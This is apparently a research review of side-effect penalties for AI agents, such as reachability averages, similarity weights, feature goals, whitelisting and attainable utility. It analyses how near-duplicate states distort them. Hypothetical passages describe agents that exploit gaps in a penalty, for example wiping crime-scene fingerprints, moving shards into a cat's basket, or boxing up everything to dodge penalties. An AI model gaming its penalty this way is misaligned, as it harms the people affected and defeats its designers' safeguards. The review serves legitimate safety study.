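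Merging near-identical states almost eliminates dilution. When a draught shuffles the dust at random among a thousand patterns, the penalty for breaking the vase is again about 0.43, compared with 0.045 for exact states at a discount factor of 0.99. It is still about 0.43 with a million patterns.

Near-miss credit can also help with irreplaceable dust if the distance treats the dust as minor. If each of ten grains adds 0.01 to the distance and the vase adds 3, losing all ten grains has a penalty of about 0.05, and breaking the vase afterwards adds about 0.45. If the vase and each grain instead add 1 apiece, losing the grains has a penalty of 0.98, and breaking the vase afterwards adds only 0.007. The designer therefore has to build the judgement that dust matters less than vases into $\delta$.

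But the average still runs over every state, so large groups of near-identical states keep their extra weight. Suppose the goals are the intact vase, the sealed vase and each of a hundred shard arrangements, and that the intact, sealed and broken conditions are each a distance of 3 apart. The penalty is then about 0.019 for breaking the vase and 0.94 for sealing it. Near-miss credit multiplies every loss by about 0.95, so the ratio between the two penalties stays at just over 50.

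### Sharing weight among similar states

The distance $\delta$ can also correct the weights. Krakovna and colleagues do not propose this, but a designer could give each state a weight equal to the inverse of its total similarity to all states, itself included:

$$w_s = \frac{1}{\sum_{s'} e^{-\delta(s,\,s')}}$$

The penalty is then the weighted sum of the losses divided by the sum of the weights. If $m$ shard arrangements are identical to one another and completely unlike anything else, each has a total similarity of $m$ and a weight of $1/m$. Together they count as one arrangement, and breaking and sealing the vase both have a penalty of 2/3.

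Ecologists use an almost identical correction to measure biodiversity. Counting species treats six kinds of barnacle as no less diverse than six dramatically different animals. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, propose a family of measures that take similarity into account. The simplest of them is

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{(Zp)_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of individuals that belong to species $i$, and $(Zp)_i$ is the average similarity between species $i$ and an individual chosen at random. When all species are equally common, this equals the sum of the weights $w_s$. Willerton (2012), in *Spread*, studies that sum as a measure of the effective number of points in a space. It lies between 1, when all the points are close together, and the actual number, when they are all far apart.

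Leinster and Cobbold's measures change little when a biologist divides one species into two similar ones. In their example, three species make up 10%, 30% and 60% of a community, and new evidence splits the largest into two equal species. The diversity measure based on the most common species doubles from 1.67 to 3.33 if it ignores similarity, but rises only to about 1.75 if the two new species have a similarity of 0.9. Describing a broken vase in more detail likewise divides one state into several near-identical ones.

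The correction works less well when different groups are somewhat similar. With a hundred identical shard arrangements and a distance of 3 between the vase's conditions, each arrangement has a similarity of about 0.05 to the intact vase. Together, the hundred similarities add up to 5, which reduces the intact vase's weight to about a sixth. The penalties are 0.25 for breaking the vase and 0.88 for sealing it. Their ratio of 3.5 is much better than 50, but grouping made the penalties equal. At a distance of 10, both penalties are about 0.67. In general, the distance has to be well above the natural logarithm of the number of near-duplicates. For the roughly $10^{24}$ images that ten flickering pixels can produce, it would have to be well above 55.

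Another set of weights, which Willerton compares with this one, removes the leftover effect. For each state, the weighted sum of all states' similarities to it must equal 1. In the shard example, the hundred arrangements together then have the same weight as the intact vase at any distance. These weights are harder to compute, and for some sets of distances they do not exist. They can also be negative. For example, a central point has a weight of about −0.08 if it has four neighbours that are each one unit from it and two units from one another. In a side-effect penalty, a negative weight would reward the agent for putting that goal out of reach.

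Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, avoid both problems by treating the items as points in Euclidean space and making nearby points share weight. Every location within a radius $r$ of at least one point contributes the same amount of weight, which is divided equally among all the points within that radius. A hundred points in the same place therefore share the weight that one point would have received. They prove that adding a near-duplicate hardly changes the weight of any point more than $2r$ away. If the three conditions of the vase are more than $2r$ apart and the shard arrangements coincide, each condition has a weight of exactly 1/3.

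Berriaud and Wattenhofer also show that counting near-duplicates together as one item conflicts with other reasonable requirements. Suppose three points lie close together, far from a fourth. Counting the three as one item gives them a total weight of 1/2. If they form an equilateral triangle, symmetry requires that each get 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two also count as one item, so they get 1/8 each and the third gets 1/4. Shrinking the whole cluster makes the two arrangements practically indistinguishable, yet their weights still differ. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore give up strictly counting near-duplicates once, so that near-identical items always get nearly equal weights. State aggregation, which sorts points into clusters and weights each cluster equally, can also make weights jump when points move only slightly.

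Computing their weights is a serious obstacle. Their guarantee for a simple sampling method requires samples in proportion to the square of the number of items. For 2,048 states, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence would take about 240 billion samples per state. An error of 0.01 is still about twenty times the uniform weight of 1/2048.

Similarity weights have had some practical success in a different problem. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and near-duplicate answers can distort the reward function learned from those choices. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard method has this weakness and that reducing the weight of similar answers removes it. In their small test on answers to a single prompt, with language models making the choices, added near-duplicates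 affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one. Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that the weighted method's weights can change abruptly when items coincide, and can differ greatly between items that are close together.

All these weights depend on a distance that someone has to supply, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer say that users must provide it. Leinster and Cobbold expect the objection that this makes the measurement subjective. They reply that diversity is subjective, because it depends on which characteristics matter to the person measuring it. In one of their examples, butterflies in a rainforest canopy are at least as diverse as those near the ground if every species is treated as completely different from the others. If species of the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, a figure they admit is arbitrary, the order reverses for most of their measures. An ecologist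 can publish both results, but an agent's penalty has to use one distance.

### Representative states and distance penalties

Krakovna and colleagues also suggest averaging over a set of representative states to reduce computation, since exact relative reachability requires comparing all pairs of states. They propose that the agent could learn separate policies for reaching distinct states and use those states as its goals.

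A designer who has a distance between states could use it to choose the representatives directly. One procedure starts with any state, repeatedly adds the state farthest from those already chosen, and stops when every remaining state is within some tolerance of a chosen one. In the shard example, suppose the arrangements are 0.1 apart and the vase's conditions are 3 apart. A tolerance of 1 gives three representatives and restores the penalties of 2/3 and 2/3, but a tolerance of 0.05 keeps all 102 states and so brings back the distortion.

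Even a well-chosen representative state may be unreachable. For example, the agent may never be able to return a dusty room to one exact state. The designer therefore also has to give credit for getting close to the representative or for reaching any state in its group.

In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) propose distance-impact penalties, which derive an auxiliary reward from a measure of distance between states, without averaging over goals. They prove that the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact, so an agent that moves a vase out of its way and later puts it back exactly where it was incurs no penalty overall. In gridworlds, the penalties prevented side effects and still allowed agents to complete their tasks.

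Without an average over goals, the number of shard arrangements has no effect. Breaking and sealing the vase have equal penalties if the distance is 3 in both cases. But the penalty now depends entirely on how distance is defined. If distance is the number of objects changed, brushing away ten grains has ten times the penalty of breaking a vase, and an agent choosing between them breaks the vase. Griffin and colleagues analyse how sensitive the agent's behaviour is to the choice of distance. They prove that a wrongly specified penalty leaves the best policy unchanged under certain conditions, and they bound the error when those conditions fail.

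### Changes inside a group

Merging states removes the penalty for any change within a merged group. If all arrangements of the shards are merged, an agent can sweep them from the dustbin into a cat's basket without penalty. If all dust patterns are merged, it can wipe away fingerprints at a crime scene, or brush aside a picture that someone has spent days making from coloured sand. Raising $\beta$ does not help, because the penalty remains zero. An agent that gains even slightly from such changes has a reason to make them, and it can make any number of them.

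The other methods similarly fail to penalize some side effects. An agent can make any change that leaves the method's chosen representatives equally reachable, or any change that the distance measure counts as zero, without penalty. A method based on controllability does not penalize damage to anything it has wrongly classified as independent of the agent.

A small positive distance makes each change count a little, and the changes add up. With near-miss credit and a distance of 0.01 per grain, breaking the vase adds 0.45 to the penalty after the agent has lost ten grains, but only about 0.003 after it has lost a thousand. To keep the vase protected in dustier rooms, the designer has to make the distance per grain smaller, and any harm that consists of moving a few grains then has almost no penalty.

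## The view that goals should be stated over features and weighted

Merging states deals with near-duplicate goals after the designer has listed every state. Other researchers avoid listing complete states by defining each goal over one or a few features of the world and leaving the rest open. "The vase is intact" is then a single goal, regardless of where the dust is. Most of these proposals also allow some goals to count for more than others.

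### From exponential to linear

A world with $d$ yes-or-no features has $2^d$ complete states but only $2d$ single-feature goals, one for each value of each feature. For example, a vase and 20 grains of dust that can each be in one of two places make 21 features, which give 2,097,152 complete states and 42 single-feature goals. Each complete state specifies the position of the vase and every grain, whereas two of the single-feature goals concern only the vase and the other 40 concern the dust.

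The penalty can still be an average of lost reachability, with a goal counted as reached in any state that has the feature. In the room with a vase and ten irreplaceable grains, there are 22 such goals, two for each object. Losing a grain or breaking the vase makes one goal unreachable and adds 1/22 to the penalty, regardless of the order in which these happen. When the goals are complete states, breaking the vase after the grains are gone adds only 1/2048.

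Suppose again that the task is worth 1 and every route disturbs all ten grains. The unavoidable penalty is $\beta \times 10/22$, so the designer can raise the scaling factor $\beta$ to 2.2, which makes the penalty for breaking the vase 0.1. The agent then breaks the vase only for a shortcut worth more than a tenth of the task's reward. With complete states, it would break the vase for a shortcut worth more than about 1/2046 of that reward.

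Stating goals over features also removes saturation. If a thousand grains each drift between two spots, there are about $10^{301}$ patterns, and an exact pattern practically never returns. But any single grain is on the left about half the time, whether the agent has taken the detour or broken the vase. The detour therefore has no penalty, and breaking the vase has a penalty of 1/2002, which is small but can be scaled up with a larger $\beta$.

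The same change helps with random rewards. Suppose each feature has an independent random reward between 0 and 1 for each of its two values, and the total reward is the sum over features. Breaking the vase then lowers the expected best reward by 1/6 however many movable grains there are, because it doesn't affect the grains' contributions. With an independent reward for every complete state, ten grains reduced that loss from 1/6 to about 0.0005.

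Stating goals over features helps less when the groups of goals are unequal in size. Suppose seven yes-or-no facts describe how the shards of a broken vase lie, which gives 128 arrangements. If each goal is a complete state, the penalty for sealing the vase is 64.5 times the penalty for breaking it. If each goal is a single feature, there are 17 goals: intact, sealed, broken, and two for each fact about the shards. Breaking the vase makes two of them unreachable and sealing it makes 16 unreachable, so the ratio is 8. The distortion now grows linearly with the number of facts about the shards instead of roughly doubling with each one, but a designer who describes the shards in great detail still gets a penalty that mostly protects goals about the shards.

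Single-feature goals also miss damage that only rules out a combination of features. Suppose the agent damages a fuse so that a lamp and a heater each still work, but not at the same time. Each of the four single-feature goals (lamp on, lamp off, heater on, heater off) remains reachable, so the penalty is 0, whereas with complete states it would be 1/4. The designer can add goals that fix two features at once, of which there are 840 in the room with 21 features. To a lesser extent, this brings back the earlier problem. In the room with ten irreplaceable grains, breaking the vase adds 1/11 to an average over pairs at the start, but 1/22 once the grains are gone.

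### Maxima and sums

A designer who has chosen features can take a maximum over them instead of an average, as Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) do in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. To stop a very powerful AI from changing the world extensively while it pursues a simple task, they propose describing the world by millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. These quantities only have to be diverse enough that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them, even if nobody cares about them for their own sake.

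The designer still has to choose the features carefully. The list cannot include the AI's own electricity consumption, because that changes as soon as the AI runs, but it can include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

The penalty compares the world in which the AI was switched on with the world in which it never was:

$$R = \max_v \big|P(v \mid \text{on}) - P(v \mid \text{off})\big|$$

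Here $v$ assigns a value to every variable. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the number of such assignments grows exponentially with the number of variables, but a maximum does not add them up, so a large group cannot outweigh a small one by size alone.

Irrelevant detail can still distort $R$. Suppose the variables are the vase's condition and the positions of 20 dust grains that a draught shuffles at random. If the AI breaks the vase, each combination of "broken" with a dust pattern goes from probability 0 to $1/2^{20}$, so $R$ is about one in a million. If the AI leaves the vase alone and arranges the dust in one fixed pattern, the probability of that combination goes from about one in a million to 1, so $R$ is almost 1, and the AI is penalized about a million times as much as for breaking the vase.

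Comparing the variables one at a time would correct the order, because the probability that the vase is broken changes by 1, while the probability that a given grain lies on the left changes by at most 1/2. This method seems closer to what Armstrong and Levinstein intended, since they describe the variables as constraints that the AI must satisfy simultaneously.

They also suggest setting the penalty to the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the expected value of any utility function in a large set. Adding near-duplicates to the set has almost no effect on this maximum. But one function that depends only on the position of a single grain is enough to give a trivial disturbance a large penalty. A single trivial goal can therefore block the agent's work, whereas under averaging it takes many of them to outweigh the vase.

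A plain sum has neither fault. Each lost feature adds its own amount, and features the agent leaves alone add nothing, however many the description contains. In the room with the vase and the dust, breaking the vase adds 1 to the sum whether there are ten grains of dust or a million. The sum still grows with the number of grains the agent disturbs, so ten disturbed grains outweigh one broken vase unless the designer gives grains smaller weights.

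### Facts changed and goals blocked

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) uses sums of this kind in symbolic planning, where a program describes each state by a list of true facts and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The paper defines three sorts of side effect. A plan has a fluent side effect if it changes a fact that isn't part of the plan's goal (a "fluent" is a fact that can change). It has a goal side effect if another agent could have achieved some goal before the plan ran and no longer can. It has a policy side effect if the other agent's way of achieving the goal no longer works, even if another way exists.

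Their example is a robot truck on its way to a factory. The truck leaks oil onto every square it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals. But it can clean up to three squares, and if it chooses them well, it blocks only one goal. The raccoon then has to take a different route to the fountain, which is a policy side effect but not a goal side effect.

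To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues rewrite the problem so that an ordinary planner can solve it. The simplest version adds a stage after the robot reaches its goal, in which the planner must check every fact that the goal left open. Each changed fact adds 1 to the plan's penalty, so the plan with the lowest penalty is the one that changes the fewest facts. To protect other agents' goals, the rewritten problem stores a copy of the final state. The planner then tries to achieve each agent's listed goals using that agent's actions, restoring the copy before each new attempt. For each goal it does not achieve, it adds that goal's weight to the penalty.

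The table shows results for three of the twelve test problems. These have three, two and four listed goals, each with a weight of 1.

| Problem | Ordinary plan | Plan that changes fewest facts | Plan that protects listed goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and animals | 17 facts changed, 3 goals blocked | 13 facts changed, 3 goals blocked | 1 goal blocked |
| Floor tiles (first version) | 6 facts changed, 0 goals blocked | 2 facts changed, 1 goal blocked | 0 goals blocked |
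| Storage (third version) | 14 facts changed, 2 goals blocked | 10 facts changed, 0 goals blocked | 0 goals blocked |

Counting changed facts equally is a poor guide to what other agents lose. With the truck, the planner changed four fewer facts than the ordinary plan but preserved no additional goals. With the floor tiles, it again changed four fewer facts but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open, which shows that fewer changes can do more harm. These are tiny problems, and Klassen and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about the size of the benefit.

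To test the effect of irrelevant detail, Klassen and colleagues created two more problems by adding first one, then two duplicates of every non-agent object to the third storage problem. No listed goal involved the duplicates. Every count of side effects stayed the same, but planning time rose from 7 to about 164 seconds for the plan that changes the fewest facts, and from 16 to about 54 seconds for the plan that protects listed goals.

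This robustness comes from the short list of goals, which Klassen and colleagues wrote themselves. They warn that a robot protecting the goals on such a list may do more damage to goals missing from it. They also note that the method needs a description rich enough to distinguish a broken vase from an intact one.

### Permitted changes to objects

Under whitelisting, the designer instead uses features to list the changes that the agent may make, and the agent is penalized for all others. TurnTrout (the pen name of Alex Turner, who later developed the attainable-utility penalty) proposed this in 2018 in *Worrying about the Vase*. The agent divides what it sees into objects and assigns each object probabilities over classes such as "vase", "shards" and "chair". When an action moves probability from one class to another, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the amount moved, unless that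 change is on the list. The designer can fill the list by showing the agent examples of acceptable changes.

Moving a grain of dust does not change its class, so the agent can scatter ten grains without penalty, but breaking a vase does change its class and is penalized. The penalty is therefore higher for breaking the vase than for scattering the dust, even without numerical weights. It also does not depend on how many ways the shards can lie, because every arrangement belongs to the class "shards".

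TurnTrout tested the idea in 100 randomly generated gridworlds, adding noise to the agent's judgement of what each object was. At reasonable levels of noise, the agent with the whitelist finished every level without a side effect, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. The program supplied the classes, so the test shows that the penalty works once the agent has suitable classes, but not where they would come from.

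The granularity problem returns because the penalty depends on how the agent divides the world into objects. TurnTrout imagines an agent that is forbidden to break up a tiled floor. If the agent later sees the floor as separate tiles, it can remove them one by one, because each tile remains a tile. A finer division can just as easily inflate the penalty. Smashing a wall incurs a penalty of 1 if the agent sees one object changing class, but 100 if it sees a hundred bricks turning to rubble.

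The classes also miss some harms. An agent can wipe a hard drive with a magnet without changing the drive's class. It can also seal a vase in an unbreakable case without penalty, since the vase is still a vase. TurnTrout thinks an agent penalized for every forbidden change, whoever causes it, might routinely put everything into some kind of protective storage before starting its task, because that may be the easiest way to avoid penalties.

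One variant replaces classes with a learned embedding, which represents each object as a point and places similar objects close together. The penalty for a change is its distance from the nearest permitted change. This avoids sharp boundaries between classes but, like the methods for merging states, depends on a good distance measure.

### Goals as sets of states

All these features have a common mathematical form. "The vase is intact" corresponds to a set of states, namely every state with an intact vase, and an agent achieves the goal by reaching any member of the set. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier paper on their logarithmic measure of a person's power, define goals in this way. They reject single states as goals because such goals are too specific in complex surroundings and behave badly when someone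 refines the model of the world. (Their 2026 paper nevertheless suggests making every state a goal.)

If the only goals are "intact" and "broken", a person who can bring about either has one bit of power, no matter how many movable grains the model includes. Each of those grains would add another bit if every state were a separate goal.

Heitzig and Potham impose two conditions on the sets. First, no state in a goal may be reachable from another state in the same goal. This holds, for example, if all the states describe the same moment, as in "the vase is intact at noon tomorrow". The person can then achieve the goal at most once, so its value, leaving delays aside, is the probability of achieving it. Second, every possible course of events must achieve at least one goal. If "intact at noon" were the only goal, a person whose vase had broken would achieve none, and the logarithm would give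 minus infinity. The designer therefore has to include "broken at noon", even if nobody wants a broken vase.

Coverage permits overlapping sets, and single-feature goals overlap heavily. In the room with 21 features, every state belongs to 21 of the 42 sets. A person who can control everything has $\log_2 42 \approx 5.39$ bits. A person who can control nothing still achieves 21 goals whatever happens, and so has $\log_2 21 \approx 4.39$ bits. Complete control over the vase and all the dust therefore adds only one bit, and breaking the vase removes about 0.035 bits. The logarithm suits goals that describe whole combinations of features, and a sum suits goals that describe one feature each, so the designer's choice of goals restricts the choice of formula.

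The overlap disappears if the sets form a partition, with every state in exactly one set. Heitzig and Potham think this may be the natural choice. A partition amounts to state aggregation, however, and near-duplicates return as soon as someone splits a set. If "broken" becomes a hundred goals, one for each arrangement of the shards, breaking the vase removes about 0.014 bits of power instead of one bit.

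Sets help only if the designer picks a few of them. A room with one vase and ten movable grains has 2,048 states and $2^{2048} - 1$ non-empty sets of states, almost all of which have no short description. Breaking the vase makes a set unreachable only if every state in it has an intact vase, which is true of about one set in $2^{1024}$. If the designer ignored the condition on reachability and averaged over every set, the penalty for breaking the vase would be below $10^{-308}$.

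In a small experiment in the 2025 paper, a robot learned to increase a person's power in a gridworld with a locked door. The possible goals were the open squares that the person might want to reach, so differences in the key's position or the door's state did not create additional goals. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without any information about which square the person wanted. A short list of position goals can therefore produce useful behaviour, but the gridworld contained no irrelevant detail that a longer list might have included.

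### Features learned from images

A program can also learn the features, as in the SafeLife experiments, which took a single random goal from a compressed image. An older robotics paper, *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer, 2018), shows what can go wrong when there are several features. It simulated two balls and a robotic arm with seven joints. The arm could grasp and move one ball, but the other drifted at random and the arm could not affect it, like flickering pixels behind a vase.

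The robot saw only 64-by-64-pixel images. Before it started to act, a neural network learned to compress such images into a short code. The network was either a standard variational autoencoder or a β-VAE, a variant that tends to produce disentangled codes, in which each number follows only one property of the scene. The researchers then paired up the numbers in the code, and each pair became a module with its own goals. A goal was a target value for one module, so in a disentangled code it could specify where one ball should be, regardless of where the other was.

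The robot chose modules at random 10% of the time and otherwise according to how much progress it was making with each. Laversanne-Finot and colleagues ran 20 trials of 10,000 attempts each and counted how many squares of a grid the movable ball visited. With the disentangled code, the robot explored as well as one whose goals used the true positions of the balls. It made sustained progress only in the modules that recorded the movable ball, so it learned to neglect the drifting one. With the standard code, the robot explored less well using modules than treating the whole code as one goal, because each module mixed information about both balls and the drifting ball therefore disturbed every goal.

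This means that learned features are useful for a side-effect penalty only to the extent that each records a separate property. If one number in the code records part of the vase's condition and part of the static on a screen, a goal that sets this number is partly about static. Laversanne-Finot and colleagues also tested an easy case, in which the training images showed both balls in every possible position. But if a vase is intact in all the training images, the code need not record its condition, because that condition never varies.

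### Weights from people

Unequal weights are much easier to supply when goals are stated over features. The 2018 paper on relative reachability suggested learning a weight for each state from human feedback. In the room with one vase and 20 grains, that would require about two million weights, and a person could not judge even a small fraction of them. With one weight per feature, a person would make 21 judgements, or only two if they gave the same answer for every grain.

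The weights can also be quite rough. Suppose the task is worth $T$, every route disturbs $n$ irreplaceable grains, and breaking the vase would save the agent $s$. The penalty is a sum, with weight $w_g$ for each grain and $w_v$ for the vase. The task stays worthwhile if $\beta n w_g < T$, and the vase is safe if $\beta w_v > s$. A suitable $\beta$ exists whenever

$$\frac{w_v}{w_g} > \frac{n s}{T}$$

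With ten grains and a shortcut worth a tenth of the task, the vase's weight only has to exceed a grain's. With a thousand grains, it has to be more than 100 times a grain's, and with a million, more than 100,000 times. People would probably agree on the first two ratios without much thought. The last ratio shows that small errors in the weight of a trivial feature still matter when the agent cannot avoid disturbing a great many such features.

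Klassen and colleagues give weights a more definite meaning. If each goal's weight is the probability that the next agent to act will have that goal, the plan with the lowest score is the least likely to block what that agent wants. A precise pattern of dust gets almost no weight, because almost nobody will try to produce it. They add that the weights could instead represent how important it is to keep a goal available, even if nobody is expected to choose it. The two readings can differ greatly for something like a fire exit, which is very unlikely to be the next thing anyone uses but which people want to stay open.

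### Weights from simplicity

An early version of the attainable-utility penalty, from 2018, needed no such judgements. It covered every utility function that a computer could calculate from the agent's history of actions and observations, and it gave simple functions more weight:

$$\sum_u 2^{-\ell(u)}\,\big|Q_u(\text{inaction}) - Q_u(\text{action})\big|$$

Here $Q_u$ is attainable utility under $u$, and $\ell(u)$ is the length in bits of a description of $u$. Each additional bit halves the weight of $u$. Nobody can carry out the full sum, because there are infinitely many computable functions.

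The weighting has a striking effect on near-duplicates. Suppose there are $n$ grains of dust and each can lie in any of $K$ spots. A goal that names one exact pattern needs about $c$ bits to explain that it concerns a dust pattern, plus $n \log_2 K$ bits to say which of the $K^n$ patterns it means. The weight of one such goal is $2^{-c} \times K^{-n}$, and the weight of the whole family is

$$K^n \times 2^{-c} \times K^{-n} = 2^{-c}$$

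The number of patterns cancels out, so the roughly one million goals for 20 grains and two spots together weigh no more than one goal with a description of $c$ bits. The family's weight still falls slowly as $n$ grows, because the description also has to state the number of grains. In the example with a hundred arrangements of shards, naming an arrangement takes about 6.6 extra bits. If the intact vase, the sealed vase and the shards as a family have equal weights, breaking the vase and sealing it each lose two thirds of the total, just as they do when the designer merges the arrangements.

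However, a goal's simplicity is a poor measure of its importance. "All the dust is on the left" has a short description no matter how many grains there are, so it gets a high weight. "The vase is intact" may need a very long description if a vase has to be defined in terms of pixels. If the vase goal takes 30 bits more than the $c$ bits that introduce the dust patterns, the family of dust goals gets about a billion times as much weight as the vase goal.

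The length of a description also depends on the language. The goal is short in a language with a word for "vase" and long in a language of pixel values. By a standard theorem, if two general-purpose programming languages can simulate each other, the lengths differ by at most a constant, the length of the simulator. But even a constant of 100 bits allows the weight of a goal to change by a factor of about $10^{30}$, so a designer influences the weights by choosing the language.

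### Weights on attributes

Economists who study diversity have a theory that combines features, sums and weights. Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, define the diversity of a set of species as the sum of the values of all attributes that at least one species in the set possesses:

$$D(A) = \sum_{a \text{ present in } A} \lambda_a$$

where $A$ is the set and $\lambda_a$ is the value of attribute $a$. Each attribute counts once, however many species share it. A second species of barnacle adds only the attributes that the first one lacks.

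The theory carries over to side effects if $A$ is the set of states that the agent can still reach. An attribute is then present if the agent can reach some state with that feature. When the agent breaks the vase, "intact" drops out of the sum, and $D$ falls by its value. For undiscounted reachability and deterministic actions, $D$ is the same as a weighted sum over single-feature goals.

Attributes also resolve the example of the train and the coloured cars. Let "train" and "car" each have a value of 10 and each car colour a value of 1. A train and a blue car together score 21, and a red car and a blue car score 12. Adding the blue car is therefore worth 11 to someone who has only the train, but 1 to someone who already has a red car. This violates Pattanaik and Xu's independence condition, as most people would want.

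Weights are still needed when each attribute is counted once. Suppose the attributes of the vase are intact, sealed, broken, and each of a hundred arrangements of the shards. If all 103 have the same value, breaking the vase loses two of them and sealing it loses 102. If intact, sealed, and broken have a value of 10 each and every arrangement has a value of 0.01, breaking the vase loses 20 out of a total of 31 and sealing it loses 21.

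Both the attributes and their values have to suit the question. Ammann et al. apply Nehring and Puppe's approach to sets of preferences, where a relevant attribute might be that someone ranks a particular option first. That attribute would be useless to biologists comparing species. In the room with the vase, the formula works equally well with "intact" or "seventh grain on the left" as an attribute, and whether the penalty is useful depends on the values the designer enters for each.

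## Whether irrelevant detail can be identified without human values

If irrelevant detail had some recognisable sign of its own, a program could remove near-duplicate goals without asking anyone what matters. There are four plausible tests, each of which calls a detail irrelevant on different grounds:

- Perception: people cannot perceive it.
- Effect: it has no noticeable effect on anything else.
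- Control: the agent cannot influence it.
- Goals: no goal that people plausibly hold depends on it.

Drifting dust, the shards of a broken vase and a colourless poison gas are useful test cases. The bucket of water that Krakovna recalled in her AXRP interview is a harder one. *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot whose fastest route runs through a shallow pool with a bucket of water at its edge. If the robot kicks the bucket into the pool, the bucket's water, which has a slightly different balance of salts, mixes with the pool's. Someone who only wants a bucketful of water can refill the bucket from the pool. If a factory needs that exact balance of salts, restoring it takes a lot of work. If the water came from the last bath that someone's husband took before he died, it can't be replaced.

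The table gives each test's answer to whether a penalty should count the detail.

| Detail | Should it count? | Perception | Effect | Control | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pattern of drifting dust | No | No: nobody can make it out | No: any pattern leads to much the same events | Yes (wrong): the agent stirs the air | No: nobody wants one pattern |
| Exact arrangement of shards | No, unless someone could step on them | Yes (wrong): anyone can see it | No, with the same exception | Yes (wrong): the agent can move them | No, with the same exception |
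| Colourless poison gas | Yes | No (wrong): it is invisible | Yes: it poisons people | Yes: the agent can release it | Yes: people want to breathe safely |
| Bucket: ordinary water | No | No: it looks like pool water | No: nothing depends on it | Yes (wrong): the robot can spill it | No: any water will do |
| Bucket: salt-balanced water | Yes | No (wrong): it looks like pool water | Yes: the factory's process fails | Yes: the robot can spill it | Yes: the factory needs it |
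| Bucket: the husband's bathwater | Yes | No (wrong): it looks like pool water | No (wrong): nothing else depends on it | Yes: the robot can spill it | Yes: his widow wants to keep it |

The perception test has the most dangerous flaw, because it can exclude harms that people can't perceive. Krakovna has used the example of poison gas to argue against limiting an agent's senses to what people can perceive. The control test keeps too much irrelevant detail, because an agent that can spill one bucket can spill them all.

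The effect test does better, but only with a threshold, because every grain of dust moves some air and so eventually alters the weather. Even with a threshold, the test misses the bathwater. A designer could count the widow's grief as an effect, but a program that predicts her grief already has information about what she values.

Combining these three tests doesn't help, because the ordinary water and the bathwater get the same answers (no, no, yes). Any rule that uses only those answers must treat the two buckets alike. The goal test distinguishes them, but only if the agent knows whose water it is and why they kept it.

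### Attempts to do without people

Donald Hobson, replying to Armstrong, tried to state the effect test without referring to human judgement. Some descriptions of a system stay useful for prediction much longer than others. For a shaken box of sand, the total mass and average speed of the grains are much more useful for predicting what happens next than a scrambled code computed from one atom's position, which is almost useless. Hobson suggested giving the robot an hour to act and then asking whether it could, within another hour, restore all the useful descriptions to what they would have been if it had done nothing. Under this test, the robot could spill the bucket into an ordinary pool, but not into water going to a nuclear reactor that would explode if the water contained the wrong salts.

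Hobson added that an effect might count as more significant the more energy it involves. Under this rule, the robot could shuffle a well-shuffled pack of cards, regardless of what the new order led to, but could not twitch its elbow in just the way that causes a hurricane. That would answer Filan's question about how to distinguish a hurricane caused deliberately from one caused by a butterfly. Hobson called this a rough sketch and said he would not be surprised if nothing like it worked.

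Armstrong replied that people's idea of "the same" does not follow physical measures. Someone who needs any liquid at all would accept purple-tinted alcohol in place of the water, while the widow would accept no replacement. Energy is a poor guide in ordinary cases too, since a bonfire releases far more of it than erasing the only copy of a novel does.

In the same discussion, Cohen suggested that an attainable-utility penalty might separate relevant from irrelevant detail by how hard things are to replace. For most goals, he argued, a refilled bucket with the same salts is as good as the original, whichever atoms it contains. Spilling a mixture that is hard to recreate would then lower attainable utility more than spilling one that is easy to recreate. This would handle the salt-balanced water without human input, though Cohen was very unsure that the penalty works so intuitively. His argument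 requires that most goals in the set not depend on individual atoms, but goals made from random rewards for fine-grained states do depend on them.

Turner thought the example missed the purpose of his penalty, which was meant to stop an agent from taking power away from people. He said that the agent would walk around the bucket and that there is no real risk in leaving it alone. He saw no need for the penalty to determine which molecules matter.

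Armstrong answered that a rule of always avoiding the bucket would not work. Almost any action does irreparable harm according to some utility function, so an agent that avoided all such harm would do nothing. Kicking the bucket can be forbidden, allowable or even necessary, and he thought only human preferences distinguish these cases.

Krakovna pointed out that the scaling factor $\beta$ handles part of this. If the robot has to put out a fire at the far end of the pool, the designer can set $\beta$ low enough for it to kick the bucket. But $\beta$ reflects the urgency of the task, not the value of the water. To treat the ordinary water and the bathwater differently, the penalty needs different weights or a state description that distinguishes them.

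### Semantic structure

In a related online exchange with Krakovna and Turner, another researcher asked whether a penalty needs semantic structure, meaning information about what kinds of things the world contains and how people regard them, or can rely on counting lost options. Krakovna had argued that such a count already treats hitting a pedestrian as worse than making a pigeon fly away, because hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options. The researcher asked about an agent that must drive over one person, several pigeons or several cats. People have particular views about such choices, and the researcher doubted that tuning a few constants could reproduce them.

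A simple calculation supports the doubt that irrelevant detail can be identified without human values. Suppose the description records only whether each creature is alive. Under a uniform average over complete states, killing one person has a penalty of 1/2 and killing two pigeons has a penalty of 3/4. To make killing the person carry the larger penalty, a richer description could include everything the person might have gone on to do, but it would have to leave out most of what the pigeons might have done.

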